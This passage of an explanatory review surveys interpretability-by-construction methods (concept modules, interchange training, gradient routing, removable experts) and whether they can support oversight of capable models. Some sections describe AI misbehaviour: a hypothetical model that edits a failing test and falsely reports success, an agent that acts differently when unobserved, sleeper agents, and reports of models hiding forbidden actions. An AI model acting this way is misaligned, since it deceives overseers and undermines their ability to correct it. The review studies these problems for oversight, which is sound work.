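An exponent of −0.060 means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 13%, and −0.070 means about 15%. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module adds a small offset that stays fixed as scale increases. In its summary, Guide Labs says the curves have the same slope and a small constant gap between them.

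However, the fitted slopes differ, and their intervals don't overlap. Taken literally, the slopes imply that the models with concepts improve faster and would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues more plausibly attribute the difference to the concept library, which is the same size in every model and so makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models with concepts do unusually badly because they can't make good use of such a large library, and this makes the curve look steeper. The same bias may explain why the estimated floors are lower with the module than without it.

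These results show no sign that the penalty grows, but they can't establish that it stays constant. For diffusion models with concepts, the interval for the floor runs from 0.14 to 2.47, which barely constrains predictions for much larger models.

The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude in the study's headline claim. The listed budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for ordinary models and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ for models with concepts. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times the largest of these, and there is no matching model without the module to compare it with.

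The small models' losses predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well. The fit with a floor predicted 2.61 nats (the unit of this loss), 0.11 below the actual value of 2.72. This means Steerling-8B gave the correct token about 10% less probability on average than predicted. A fit without a floor missed by 0.47 nats. Developers can therefore roughly forecast the loss of a model with concepts, but measuring how the module affects the loss at that size would require an ordinary model trained in the same way.

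Madsen and colleagues also found that all four of their interpretability measures improved with compute, in both pairs of families. Their forecasts for Steerling-8B were close for three of the measures. For example, the share passing through concepts was 0.876, against a forecast of 0.915. The forecast for the fourth, the overlap between known and unknown parts, depended heavily on the method. They predicted 2.16 from compute alone, and the actual value of 1.55 was better than that. When they used parameters and data separately, which fitted the small models better, they predicted 0.62, so the actual value was much worse than expected.

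### Benchmarks against other models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size. The table gives each model's average score, before instruction training, on seven benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
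| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

The other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B scores about 11% lower, though it was trained with much less compute. Madsen and colleagues add that it beats the models trained with similar amounts of compute. It does beat LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA used about as much compute as those two and scored ten points higher than Steerling-8B. LLaDA is also the closest comparison, because it is a diffusion model too.

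The gap was wider after instruction training. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6, compared with 54.7 for LLaDA and an average of 43.1 for the four other models tested. Some of the gap is probably unrelated to the concepts. Steerling-8B's main training data contained little mathematics or code, and a poorly chosen masking schedule damaged its general knowledge until the second training stage restored it. These comparisons show that a model with a concept module can perform as well as open models from 2023, but they can't separate the module's effect on performance from the effects of different data and training.

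### Changing the concepts to change the output

If the model uses its concepts, changing them should change what it writes. Madsen and colleagues first tested this late in the main training run by adding a concept's direction to the hidden states in several layers. A language model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality.

| Method | Concept expressed | Text quality | Combined score |
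|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Adding its direction | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Adding its direction, after second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Before the second stage, adding a concept's direction expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but made the text much worse. Less common concepts were especially hard to steer, and roughly a third never became active however strongly the researchers steered. The model's training had not included such changes, so the validity condition failed. During the second stage, the researchers trained the model to activate an added concept and make words associated with it more likely. Steering then roughly matched a simple prompt on the combined score.

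Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, independently tested Steerling-8B on medical triage. They asked it to identify which of 400 patient messages and case descriptions needed action, then overrode the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard. Before the overrides, the model missed 85 hazards and caught 47 in the 200 cases written by physicians. The most successful of the fixed settings, which switched the hazard concepts off, corrected 17 of the misses but lost 25 of the correct detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

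Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contribute very little to the model's internal representation, partly because 99.92% of the known activations were below 0.01. The remaining 0.08% amounts to about 27 active concepts per case, which is close to what a limit of 32 per token would produce. This sparsity is part of the design, so it doesn't show that the concepts are unimportant.

The task was also a poor fit for the model. The version released at the time had not been trained to follow instructions, and it flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones, barely better than chance. The model may have contained little knowledge of hazards for the concepts to control. Basu and colleagues describe the library as medical, but only about 8% of it concerns medicine. They changed activations only in the concept module, while Guide Labs' own method also changes them in earlier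 layers.

The test is still evidence against assuming that a named concept is a reliable control. The researchers chose concepts associated with correct detections, but changing them did no better than changing random ones. A post hoc method did better on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Basu and colleagues calculated a direction from the difference between the model's internal activations on hazards it caught and hazards it missed. Adding this direction at high strength corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost 4 of 65 correct detections, though they did not test a random direction at the same strength.

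## Training a network to follow a known algorithm or keep a function in a known place

Steerling-8B's labels describe the concepts in its final sum, but its design doesn't specify how the transformer computes them. Designers who already know a good procedure for a task can train a network to carry it out in chosen parts of the network. If they don't know a procedure, they can still choose which part of the network should hold a particular skill or body of knowledge.

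### Swapping intermediate results between inputs

Suppose designers want a network to add three numbers by first computing x + y and then adding z. The ordinary loss checks only the total, which the network could reach in some other way. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention training, which also tests the intermediate step:

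1. The designers write the procedure as a causal model, a list of variables and the rules that connect them. Here the rules are s = x + y and total = s + z.
2. They assign s to certain neurons.
3. They run the network on one input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations of those neurons.
4. They run it on another input, (1, 2, 3), but overwrite those neurons with the recorded activations.
5. The same swap in the causal model gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the loss penalises any other output.

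A network could keep only x in the assigned neurons and pass y and z along other routes. Its totals would all be correct without the swap, but after the swap it would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, so training would change its weights.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, every such swap has the same effect in the network as in the causal model. But inputs of three single-digit numbers form a million ordered pairs, and text inputs form vastly more, so training covers only a sample of them. This is a soft constraint, and a low loss is evidence only about swaps like those in the sample.

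The smallest example is a network with two neurons that decides whether two inputs are both true. Each neuron should represent one input but also gives the other a weight of 0.05. The network was right on all four input combinations, yet 6 of the 32 possible swaps gave a wrong answer. One training update corrected all six by adjusting other parameters and left the 0.05 weights unchanged. A network can therefore score perfectly on swaps while its neurons still carry some information about the wrong input, as long as that information doesn't change the answers.

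The loss also does not constrain neurons that have no assigned variable. In the addition network, one such neuron could add x to the total while another subtracted it, and no swap of s would reveal this. A stricter loss also swaps the unassigned neurons one at a time and penalises any change in the output. This constrains more of the network, but still only on the sampled inputs.

#### Structure that holds only where training enforced it

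Geiger and colleagues tested the method on images of four handwritten digits in a grid, where the top-left digit determined which of the other three the network had to report. The training images left out some combinations, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, so the test images differed systematically from them. The causal model had one variable for each digit.

| Training method | Correct, training images | Correct, test images | Correct after swaps, training | Correct after swaps, test |
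|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Swaps within a position | 99.4% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Swaps within and between positions | 99.6% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Extra images with digits exchanged | 99.4% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |

In the second row, the network followed the causal model almost perfectly on training images but hardly at all on test images, so training with this loss does not guarantee that a network will follow the model on new images. Swapping representations between positions solved the problem because it could put the network's representation of a 1 in the top-right position, where no training image had a 1. Exchanging digits in the images themselves worked nearly as well, so much of the gain probably came from supplying the missing combinations.

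A language task shows more clearly that a network can behave correctly without having the intended structure. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a 12-layer transformer, to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. They assigned a single variable, the logical relation between the two verb phrases, to the activations at one word's position. When the variable was in layer 6 or later, the network was nearly 100% correct both on ordinary inputs and after swaps. Another network, trained with extra sentences, also answered ordinary inputs perfectly but did very badly on swaps, because it had learned the task without the designers' intermediate step.

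Placing the variable in the first few layers worked less well, so designers need to know roughly where a network can compute each step. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) also notes that different assignments can give different results. The technique suits narrow skills with clear rules, such as the spelling tasks in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022).

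### Transformers that convert into code

Designers can also fix the kinds of steps a network may take and let training choose the algorithm. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a transformer so that software can translate it into Python. The transformer's residual stream consists of separate named variables. Each attention head reads a fixed set of these variables. Some heads use a rule to pick one token and copy a value from it into a new variable, while others count matching tokens. Each MLP is a lookup table.

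In one task, the network reads a sequence such as "a1b2b2a" and must output the number that followed the final letter when it appeared earlier, which here is 1. The learned program has two attention heads. The first copies the previous token to each position, so the position of the 1 also holds "a". The second starts at the final "a", finds the position that holds a copied "a", and outputs the number there. The program got every held-out example right.

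Training can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice gradually, so the network starts with weighted mixtures of the options. A setting called the temperature falls during training, which concentrates the weight on one option. At the end, the most likely option becomes permanent, so the constraint is strictly enforced only in the finished program.

On five of seven small tasks, such as sorting and reversing a sequence, the best programs got more than 99% of individual outputs right. They got only 76% right when ranking symbols by frequency. On recognising names in news text, the program did better than a standard transformer, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1 against 70.5. But standard transformers did better on most of the small tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training procedure, since people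 can write correct programs for many tasks on which training fails.

#### What the code reveals

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, retrained such programs and counted an answer as correct only if every part of it was right. For ranking by frequency, 83% of individual outputs were right but only 16% of whole answers. For addition, the figures were 75% and 3%.

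The code was most useful on a simpler task, counting how often each symbol occurs in a sequence. One program had a perfect test score, but a solver found that it answered 6 when given seven copies of the symbol 4. The code showed that the program counted to seven correctly but had no way to output 7, because no training example had required that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models. All five were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols. Few results in interpretability are this complete, though exhaustive checks are possible only for very small tasks.

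Lee and colleagues could explain single mistakes in the programs for ranking by frequency, but not the whole algorithm. The programs had more than 2,000 lines and 96 attention and MLP components. Each rule was readable, but the answer depended on a sum of many learned weights. Given the sequence 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one program answered 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. It had counted the fours correctly, but in the final sum this count lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4.

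Making the choices permanent also reduced accuracy. One addition model got 90.5% of whole answers right while its choices were still mixtures, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.2%. With better training data, the best addition program eventually reached 76.3%, and the solver still found errors.

### Layers whose weights show what they compute

In an ordinary MLP, a weight's effect depends on the input, because a neuron that outputs zero passes nothing on. Researchers therefore usually run data through the layer to find out what it does. A bilinear layer replaces the usual nonlinear function with multiplication. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them:

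neuron = (w · x)(v · x)

Multiplying out the brackets gives a fixed coefficient for each pair of inputs, which anyone can calculate from the weights w and v without running any data. For example, a neuron that multiplies x₁ by x₂ computes

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The right-hand side shows that inputs with the same sign raise the output and inputs with opposite signs lower it. The same method, eigendecomposition, works for any weighted sum of such neurons. It produces a list of input patterns, each with a number that measures how strongly it raises or lowers the output.

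This hard constraint on the form of the computation requires no knowledge of the task, but someone still has to find out what x₁ and x₂ represent, and superposition can make that as difficult as before. The number of coefficients also grows quickly with the number of inputs, reaching about 8.4 million per output for 4,096 inputs. A second bilinear layer produces products of four inputs, and a third produces products of eight. Ordinary attention doesn't fit this form.

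Kolmogorov–Arnold networks serve a similar aim. Each connection applies a learned curve that people can plot. The survey of intrinsic interpretability by Gao and colleagues cites evidence that as these networks grow, they often train less stably, need more computation and perform worse than ordinary MLPs.

### Confining knowledge to chosen parameters

For some purposes, an overseer only needs to know where a capability is located in a network, so they can switch it off or monitor when the model uses it. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) control where a capability is learned by choosing which weights each training example can change. For a text about viruses, the procedure calculates the usual weight updates but applies them only in a region reserved for virology.

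Blocking updates doesn't guarantee that the knowledge stays in the intended region, because the network can learn the same facts from unlabelled texts. Researchers test whether it stayed there by ablating the region and measuring the loss on virology and on other text. They then retrain the network on a little virology, since knowledge that was only hidden comes back quickly. They compare the results with those from data filtering, in which a model never sees the labelled texts.

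In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to one region. Ablating that region raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on general text, so the damage was not specific to biology. Biology text was affected more than general text only after brief repair training on general text. Even after retraining on two virology examples, the loss on biology text was 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text. The effect was almost as large when they left the 20 routed words out of the measurement.

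This spread to related material, which they call absorption, is the main advantage over filtering. Once a region contains useful virology features, unlabelled virology texts tend to use and update those features too. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured absorption in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After ablation, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

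Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Retraining it to the level of an ordinary model took 92 million tokens of biology, the same as for a strictly filtered model. A model that had biology suppressed after training needed 13 million. Routing slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. They caution that loss is only a stand-in for dangerous ability, and that someone could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

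#### Removable modules in larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) adds a small module to each MLP layer for every restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. During training, the label on a text determines which module is active, and a developer can later switch modules on or off for different users. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results closely matched those of models trained separately on filtered data, and required one training run instead of five.

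Removing a module removes only the knowledge specific to its subject. In a test on children's stories, a model without its module for stories about deadlines still predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. A model trained with the deadline stories filtered out did as well as an ordinary model at 65%, so the remaining ability came from general knowledge of stories rather than a failure of the module.

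Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, move hazardous knowledge within mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. The researchers add new experts, train the router to send hazardous material to them, and delete them before release. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deletion lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a general knowledge test by less than 3 points.

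Some of the knowledge remained in the model, so Jin and colleagues also suppress it with a conventional method. After 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% for the best alternative. However, their procedure keeps the removable experts attached during that training and deletes them afterwards. The comparison is therefore better evidence for a developer using the procedure before release than for how well the released model would withstand training by someone else.

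#### Confining a behaviour instead of a subject

Cloud and colleagues also tested routing on behaviour that changes when it is unobserved. An agent in a five-by-five grid could reach either a diamond, the intended goal, or a ghost, which it was meant to avoid. The trainers could see which one it reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which outcomes they would see. Ordinary reward training produced an agent that avoided ghosts when observed and went to nearby ghosts when unobserved.

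With routing, each observed episode updated either a diamond module or a ghost module, and the trainers then used only the diamond module. With 5% of outcomes visible, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as many visible. The result is encouraging because no reward in this setting could have specified the desired behaviour. But Cloud and colleagues call the setting simplistic, and the method works only if the network still behaves sensibly after a module is removed.

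### Concentrating a circuit after training

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) simplifies the circuit behind one behaviour in an existing model by alternating between pruning and training. Each round ranks the remaining connections between attention heads and MLPs by their effect on the behaviour and cuts up to 30% of them. The method then trains a small set of added weights so that the model reproduces its original outputs using only the connections that are left. If accuracy on the behaviour falls by more than 5 percentage points, or a measure of general language ability worsens by more than 5%, the method undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

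Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in eight models of up to 4 billion parameters. The condensed circuits were smaller than those from the best search of the unchanged model in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without the training step, the same procedure gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so most of the reduction came from changing the model. Nineteen circuits were small enough to test every subset, which proved that 11 contained no unnecessary connections.

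The pruned circuits in the February replication showed that a small circuit may not describe the original model, and here training adds another way for the two to differ. Senthil Kumar reports that condensed circuits chose the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test examples, but their internal computation may still differ. Earlier researchers had worked out an algorithm in GPT-2 for completing a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". Swapping one of that algorithm's variables had the predicted effect in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit but only 64.5% in the unmodified model. Condensation seems to have made the computation neater than it originally was, which is fine for a developer who deploys the condensed model, but less so for one who wants to understand the original.

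The method also counts connections without measuring the complexity inside each head or MLP. It raised perplexity, a loss-based measure of general language ability (lower is better), by a median of 9% on text the procedure had not monitored.

### What designers must know first

| Method | What designers need in advance | How it is enforced | Largest model in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention training | An algorithm's variables and a place for each | Soft, through the loss | BERT, 12 layers |
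| Transformer Programs | A set of readable operations | Hard in the finished program | 6 layers, short sequences |
| Gradient routing with modules | Texts labelled by subject | Rules on which weights each text updates | 5 billion parameters |
| Removable experts | Texts labelled by subject | Rules on updates, plus penalties on the router | 35 billion parameters |
| Circuit condensation | Pairs of prompts with different correct answers | Hard cuts, with soft training to match outputs | 4 billion parameters |

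Designers specify the least about the computation in the largest models. Labelling virology texts is feasible for a model of any size, but the labels only determine where the network stores its knowledge of virology. The module that stores it is as hard to interpret as any other part of the network.

Interchange intervention training could in principle reveal much more about a network, but it requires knowing the correct output after every swap. For addition, a rule gives that output. If the task is to judge whether a contract is fair, nobody can list the intermediate variables, and two competent lawyers may reach the same verdict through different ones. The designers would also have to know the right verdict for a hybrid case in which one step of the reasoning comes from another contract. They can specify a single step they understand, as in the BERT experiment, but then the rest of the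 network is unconstrained and coverage is low.

Labels are similarly limited, because they can pick out virology, which has its own papers and vocabulary, more easily than planning or persuasion, which run through almost every kind of text. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it. A model needs both planning and persuasion for ordinary work, so even if a developer managed to confine planning to one module, switching it off would disable much of what makes the model useful.

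## Whether readable structure is enough to oversee a capable model

Planning and persuasion are among the abilities an overseer would most want to inspect, but they are hard to confine to one module. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads Claude's developer, Anthropic, hopes for a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie, deceive or seek power. Such a scan would have to establish whether a model is deceiving anyone, what goals it is pursuing, and what it will do in situations nobody has tested.

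### What an overseer would see

Suppose a model is asked to fix a bug but can't get the last test to pass, so it edits the test and reports that it has fixed the bug. A list of the concepts active in the model might include "software testing" and "status reports", but the same concepts would be active if the report were true. The deception lies in the mismatch between the result the model registered and the one it reported, which a list of concepts doesn't show.

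A circuit diagram could show more. If it showed where the model stored the test result, researchers could change that result from "passed" to "failed" and see whether the report changed too. An honest model's report would change, while this model would report success either way. A model that ignored the result would do the same, so the researchers would also have to show that the failure led this model to edit the test.

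A model's goals are harder to read. A model that aims for working code and one that aims for a high score behave alike as long as the grader catches every shortcut. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, warns in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that penalising bad behaviour could produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid the penalty. Researchers could tell the two models apart with a circuit that showed whether the decision to edit the test depends on what the grader checks, but they would have to find that variable and trace its effect through a long series of actions. In a comment on the announcement by Gao and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how their method could scale to circuits for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more neurons and attention channels than the few in the string-closing circuit.

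Tests alone can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in a million requests, 10,000 test requests have a 99% chance of missing it, but the model would do it about 100 times a day in a service that handles 100 million daily requests. A list of active concepts doesn't help, because it describes only inputs that someone has already run. A circuit can support predictions about new inputs, as the bracket-counting circuit did for long lists, but nobody can make such predictions about a large model's general abilities. Christiano points out that researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems but can't work out that rate by analysing the model, so they don't know which changes in the problems would make it fail.

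### Labels that name topics rather than intentions

Nearly all of Steerling-8B's labels name topics. Adding a "deception" topic would not reliably show when the model is deceiving someone, because a passage can discuss deception without deceiving anyone, and a false status report need not mention it. To train a concept that tracks the model's own deception, designers would need examples in which they already knew the model was deceiving someone.

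Barez and colleagues describe how a safety team could wrongly conclude that a model has become safer. The team selects the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds that none of them contributes to deception, but features with harmless-looking descriptions could still be producing it.

An overseer may not need a label for an intention if the intention leaves a detectable trace. Barez and colleagues cite research on "sleeper agents", models with deceptive behaviour that standard tests miss. They note that a later team detected this behaviour from the models' activations. Researchers had created the models deliberately, so the later team knew what to look for, and the result is weaker evidence about deception that develops by itself.

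Descriptions in ordinary sentences can also express more than a fixed list of labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The reconstruction can be good only if the description carries much of the activation's information. Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

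The training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked these cases with independent methods. The method addresses the problem of topic labels well, but it works on models that nobody designed to be readable, so it gives developers no reason to impose structure.

### Readable parts in an unreadable whole

Even if every part of a model were accurately labeled, a person could not read all the labels. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he suspects that even a small model may contain a billion. At one minute each, one person would need 250 working years to read 30 million descriptions, without considering how the features interact. Even in the much smaller Transformer Programs for ranking symbols, each rule was readable but nobody could explain the whole algorithm.

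Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, believes that most neurons in ordinary models are already readable. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model. It estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The essay also revisits InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer had almost no easily interpreted neurons. Ordinary architectural improvements, with no change in size or training data, made 99–100% of them easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that superposition was the wrong explanation for that model.

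If this is right, ordinary training has already mostly solved the problem that sparsity constraints are meant to solve. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. But sparsity did make neurons much more readable in Korznikov and colleagues' five-layer models, so the need for it may depend on a model's size or on how researchers measure readability.

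A description of each neuron doesn't explain how millions of them jointly produce a decision. In a forum reply in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that an original motivation for this research was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. A neuron that has one function on ordinary text could have a different one on text unlike anything in the audit.

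People maintain complex systems without understanding all of them at once. A programmer investigating a fault reads only the relevant part of a program. An overseer could similarly trace one important decision by a model, and AI agents could do most of the tracing. However, programmers design modules to have few connections, whereas even the small bracket-counting circuit had hundreds of connections to the rest of the network.

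Evidence on whether interpretability tools help AI agents is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents given their text descriptions beat other methods at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. But Barez and colleagues cite another study in which tools for reading activations gave agents no clear advantage over behavioural tests.

### Decisions made outside the readable part

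Barez and colleagues argue that examining only part of a model creates false confidence. In their hypothetical case, an overseer examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that the model has no deception circuit, though the circuit could be in the other 70%. They estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

High average coverage offers little protection against rare behaviour. If Steerling-8B's residual alone determined one token in every 10,000, the average share of the prediction that goes through concepts would fall by less than 0.01 percentage points, though one of those tokens could approve a fraudulent payment.

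Overseers can reduce this risk by checking coverage for each decision. For example, a company could require human approval for any payment in which the residual's share exceeded 5%. This would be useful even if nobody understood the rest of the model.

The check would also stop harmless payments whenever the model used the residual for an innocent reason. More seriously, it covers only the last step, not the unreadable layers that activate the concepts. An overseer should therefore describe exactly what they examined. For example, Barez and colleagues recommend reporting that no deception circuit was found among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that none exists.

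### Whether the labels survive further training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Labels for a model's components that were accurate before this stage may be inaccurate afterwards. Instruction training had already blurred the line between known and unknown concepts in Steerling-8B. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes changes in what components mean during training as perhaps the most challenging problem for its approach.

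Developers already depend on one readable record of a model's work, the reasoning it writes before giving an answer. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that this record may be becoming less useful. His *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings show that a readable record can cover less of a model's work as models improve, though they don't establish that reinforcement learning caused the change.

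Training against a readable signal can also make that signal less informative. Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. The test would be independent only if the two sets have different weaknesses.

A hard limit on how many neurons are active would survive further training, but the neurons could come to represent different things. Developers could freeze the directions through which named concepts affect the output, but earlier layers could still learn to activate those concepts in new circumstances. The practical answer is to retest the labels after every stage of training, which is easier in a model with named concepts because researchers know where each concept is supposed to be.

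### Competing research strategies

Some researchers want developers to design models from the start so that people can understand them. Rudin makes this case for high-stakes decisions, and Guide Labs has extended it to general text. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) call for modular, sparse models with permanent logs that link each decision to the circuits behind it. They argue that auditors, insurers and buyers could then check how a model works as well as how it behaves.

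Goodfire also wants to shape models during training, but says it is "not interested in hard-wiring specific preconceptions into the model". Its approach, "intentional design", uses interpretability tools to see what a training example would teach a model and to control what the model learns from it. For example, if a text solves maths problems in the style of a pirate, a developer might want the model to learn only the maths. Goodfire says its current techniques mostly shape fairly simple behaviours. The approach avoids Sutton's objection to hand-built structure, but it depends on the post hoc methods that interpretability by construction was supposed to make less necessary.

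Others would use constrained models mainly to study unconstrained ones. Gao and colleagues' method is too expensive for frontier models, so they mainly aim to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They expect that such a model could help researchers develop a general theory of cognition. Developers could also use sparse models to study narrow but important behaviours in dense models, through bridges like those Gao and colleagues have tested.

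A reference model is informative only if it works the same way as the model being overseen. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can give the same outputs through different computations, so one may have a deception circuit even if the other does not. A reference model at the level of GPT-3 may also be too weak to show the kinds of deception that worry overseers of current models.

#### Working on models as they are

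The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks in full. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift toward problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, with experiments to measure progress. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cites as an influential example Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

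Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly pursued a complete understanding of how models work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text looks more feasible. Anthropic already relies on such tools for some of its monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

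These decisions are evidence that full explanations of unconstrained models will not arrive soon. They are weaker evidence against building models to be interpretable, because the difficulty of understanding unconstrained models is the main reason to build constrained ones. However, a developer that needs to investigate an incident this year can't wait for a new kind of model.

#### Doubts about mechanistic explanation

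Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the search for mechanistic explanations is misguided. In their view, neural networks are complex systems whose behaviour is unlikely to reduce to mechanisms simple enough for people to understand. They recommend that researchers start with patterns across the whole network rather than with individual neurons and circuits.

Research on very small networks gives this view some support. Barez and colleagues describe how one team explained networks trained on group operations, the algebraic rules for combining things such as rotations. A second team found the explanation incomplete and proposed another, and a third team then showed that both were incomplete.

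*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people.

Designers can make a model easier to understand by choosing a network with simpler mechanisms. But if a capable model needs millions of facts and rules, a complete explanation will be long however they are arranged. An overseer can avoid this problem only by asking a narrower question, such as whether one decision depended on whether anyone was watching.

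Christiano takes nearly the opposite position to Hendrycks and Hiscott and expects every regularity in a network's behaviour to have a good explanation. The Alignment Research Center hopes to find these explanations automatically and use them to predict how a model will behave in new situations. The explanations might not need to be short enough for a person to read, because a computer could calculate the predictions. Christiano thinks finding them is less likely than not to be tractable, and gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

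### What a frontier developer might adopt

The extra compute a constraint requires matters most to a developer with close competitors. If a developer's compute quadrupled every year, a constraint that made training take ten times as much compute would put its models about 20 months behind, and one that made it take a hundred times as much would put them more than three years behind. Amodei has suggested that democracies with a lead of one or two years in AI could use part of it to work on interpretability. On these assumptions, even a tenfold increase would use up most of that lead, and sparse weights are estimated to need at least a hundredfold increase. A concept module probably needs far less extra compute, but nobody has measured how much at the scale of a frontier model.

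Developers also have commercial reasons to be interested in interpretability. Amodei notes that the law requires an explanation for some decisions, such as those on mortgages, and expects interpretability to be an advantage in industries that value explanations. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire in 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. That work is about interpreting ordinary networks, so his interest does not suggest that OpenAI plans to constrain its models.

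#### Constraining one component

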